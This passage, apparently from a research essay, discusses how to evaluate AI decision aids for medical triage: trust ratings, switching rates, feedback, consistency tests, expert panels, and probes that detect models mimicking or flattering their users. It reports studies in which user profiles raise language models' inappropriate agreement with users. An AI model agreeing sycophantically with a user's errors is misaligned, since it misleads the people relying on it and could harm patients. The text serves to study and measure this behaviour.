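| Right in the end, all conflict cases | 70 of 150 | 110 of 150 |

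Trustors rated systems C and D equally and switched to their answers equally often, but they used D far better. With C, they switched more readily when the system was wrong than when it was right. They got fewer right answers than the 100 they would have got by always following C, but with D they got more than 100.

Real trust ratings can also fail to reflect such differences. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that either did or didn't highlight the words behind its answer. Average trust was 4.40 with highlighting and 4.45 without. People whose first answer was wrong switched to the right advice 39% of the time with highlighting and 30% without, a difference on the border of statistical significance. Participants resisted wrong advice about equally often, 69% of the time with highlighting and 72% without.

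The rates ignore cases in which the system confirms a person's mistake, which is a serious gap when the two share errors. A person could use adviser A, from the example near the start, perfectly and still gain little. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) makes the related point that the rates measure how people use advice, and that judging the final decisions requires a separate measure. Researchers should therefore report final accuracy over all cases, including those in which the person and the system agree.

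Asking for a first answer can also change behaviour. Fogliato and colleagues cite earlier work in which people over-relied on AI less often when they had to answer before seeing its advice. If doctors normally see the advice at once, a test that makes them answer first may underestimate over-reliance. Researchers could show some doctors the advice immediately and compare their final accuracy with that of doctors who answer first. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for a first answer and only 4 showed the advice at once (some did both). Twenty of the 22 tested novices, who may treat advice differently from doctors.

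### Feedback and repeated use

People may trust a system that agrees with them because they take agreement as a sign of accuracy, or because they like being agreed with. Feedback can help separate these explanations. A study could show half of its doctors the correct answers during a first set of cases. If agreement no longer affects those doctors' trust in a second set, they were probably using it as a sign of accuracy. If it still does, they may value agreement for its own sake, or they may not have had enough feedback to judge the systems.

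The evidence that feedback shrinks the effect of agreement is mixed. In Lu and Yin's experiment, the effect seemed to disappear with feedback. Fogliato and colleagues found little effect even without feedback. Among their 493 participants, those who got no feedback switched about 9 percentage points more often to a model that had agreed with them on half of the hard cases than to one that had agreed on a tenth. This difference was borderline significant, and more agreement didn't raise switching further. Participants who got feedback showed no such increase.

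Agreement had a clearer effect on people's confidence in their own predictions, but again only without feedback. Confidence was 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale when the model had agreed with them on half of the hard cases rather than a tenth. People may therefore become surer of themselves without relying on the system any more. The researchers excluded 369 of their original 862 participants for failing attention checks.

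Pescetelli and Yeung, however, found that agreement still affected how people with feedback responded to advisers. It seems that feedback often weakens the effect but doesn't reliably remove it.

A few cases with feedback may not be enough to show which system decides better. If one system is right 85% of the time and another 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated, the worse one will do at least as well about one time in six over 20 cases, but less than 1% of the time over 100. Repeated use helps doctors judge a system only if they find out when it is wrong. Jones and colleagues report that people relied heavily on chatbots in early conversations, and that this reliance fell when they saw mistakes but didn't grow with a good record. A system that resembles its user could therefore keep this early trust for a long time if nobody sees its mistakes.

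A more demanding test would lower both systems' accuracy halfway through and record how soon doctors notice. If they take longer with the system tuned to them, resemblance is making them less alert. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* found that relatively few studies measure reliance after a system's performance gets worse. Such a test needs many cases with known answers and doctors who will come back several times.

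### Probes for mimicry

Other tests examine the system alone, so a developer can easily repeat them for every new version. In the simplest, the developer keeps the case fixed and changes what the system is told about the trustor. The system answers once with no profile, once with the trustor's profile, once with somebody else's, and once with a profile that reverses the trustor's preferences.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the first three conditions and found that users' own profiles increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The effect fell to 3.9 points when a long technical conversation separated the profile from the question. Without any profile, conversations with personal content raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when they came from a different invented user. A probe should therefore include both a profile and conversation history if the real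 system will have both.

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reversed a user's preference between two options, and 94.8% of the responses switched sides. They seem to have used questions that had already produced sycophantic answers, so the figure probably overstates how often this happens.

If a doctor's profile changes from cautious to bold, a triage system may reasonably change which patient it puts first, but it has no good reason to change its estimate of how long each patient can wait. Researchers should ask about both priorities and facts in each case, and count only changes in the factual answers as mimicry.

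The results of such probes vary widely across models and tasks. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), giving models personal information about users did not significantly change how often eight of the nine models agreed with users' wrong answers to exam questions. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that user profiles increased agreement in some models but not in GPT 5.1. A hospital therefore can't rely on results for another model and should test its own system with realistic profiles of its doctors.

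The next test uses decisions the system hasn't seen. Researchers tune the system on half of a doctor's past cases, check that the other half contains no reworded versions of those cases, and then score the system on that other half. As before, they should compare this score with how well the system predicts other doctors' decisions.

Even a system that matches a particular doctor may do so partly by copying that doctor's errors, so the last test uses cases the doctor is known to have got wrong. Suppose there are 20 such cases. The system tuned to this doctor repeats 12 of the mistakes, while systems tuned to other doctors repeat an average of 5, so the tuning has probably added about seven mistakes. Researchers can make the same comparison on cases the doctor got right to see whether tuning also added correct answers. A doctor who is wrong 10% of the time has to answer about 200 cases to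 produce 20 mistakes. Choosing harder cases would reduce that number, but the system might then look worse than it would in ordinary work.

### When experts disagree

Most of these tests need correct answers, which many triage decisions don't have. Researchers can still measure parts of decision quality.

Researchers can check the factual estimates behind each decision against medical records, which is fairly easy if good records exist. But records show only what happened under the treatment each patient received, and a system can get every fact right and still weigh the facts in a way that few doctors would accept.

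Researchers can also include options that are worse than an alternative under any reasonable set of priorities. For example, two evacuation plans might carry the same patients in the same order, but one takes longer for everybody. Such cases are easy to write, and they let researchers vary resemblance and quality separately without an answer key. One system could share a medic's priorities but sometimes choose the slower plan, while another could have different priorities but never choose it. However, this method catches only gross errors.

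Researchers can test whether a system is consistent by giving it equivalent versions of the same case. It should make the same choice if they change the patients' names, list the patients in a different order, or describe a 90% chance of survival as a 10% chance of death. Computers can produce thousands of such pairs, though an expert has to confirm that the changes are irrelevant. Passing these tests doesn't show that a system decides well, because it could make the same wrong choice each time.

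Doctors should answer some equivalent cases too, because their consistency limits how well any system can match them. If a doctor gives the same answer to only 85% of repeated yes-or-no cases, even the best possible system would match, on average, only 85% of the doctor's decisions if the inconsistency is concentrated in a few cases, or 92% if it is spread evenly. A higher score would suggest that the system had access to the answers.

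Expert panels can judge whole decisions. The experts shouldn't know whether a person or a system made each decision, and they should say whether it is defensible rather than whether they would have made it themselves. They should score the medical facts and the priorities separately, as in a structured interview. The panel should include people with different priorities, so that researchers can check whether experts give higher marks to systems that share theirs. Even a varied panel may share a mistaken belief about medicine, and its time is expensive. If five experts each spend three minutes per decision on 200 decisions from each of four systems, the panel needs 200 hours in total.

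Later outcomes, such as deaths and complications, don't depend on anyone's opinion of the decision. But somebody still has to choose which outcomes count, and the available measure may be poor. Fogliato and colleagues predicted rearrest because they could observe it, but warned that it is heavily biased and only imperfectly related to reoffending. Luck also affects outcomes, so researchers need large samples. A trial would need about 3,200 patients per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 8%. A developer might well replace both systems before the trial ended.
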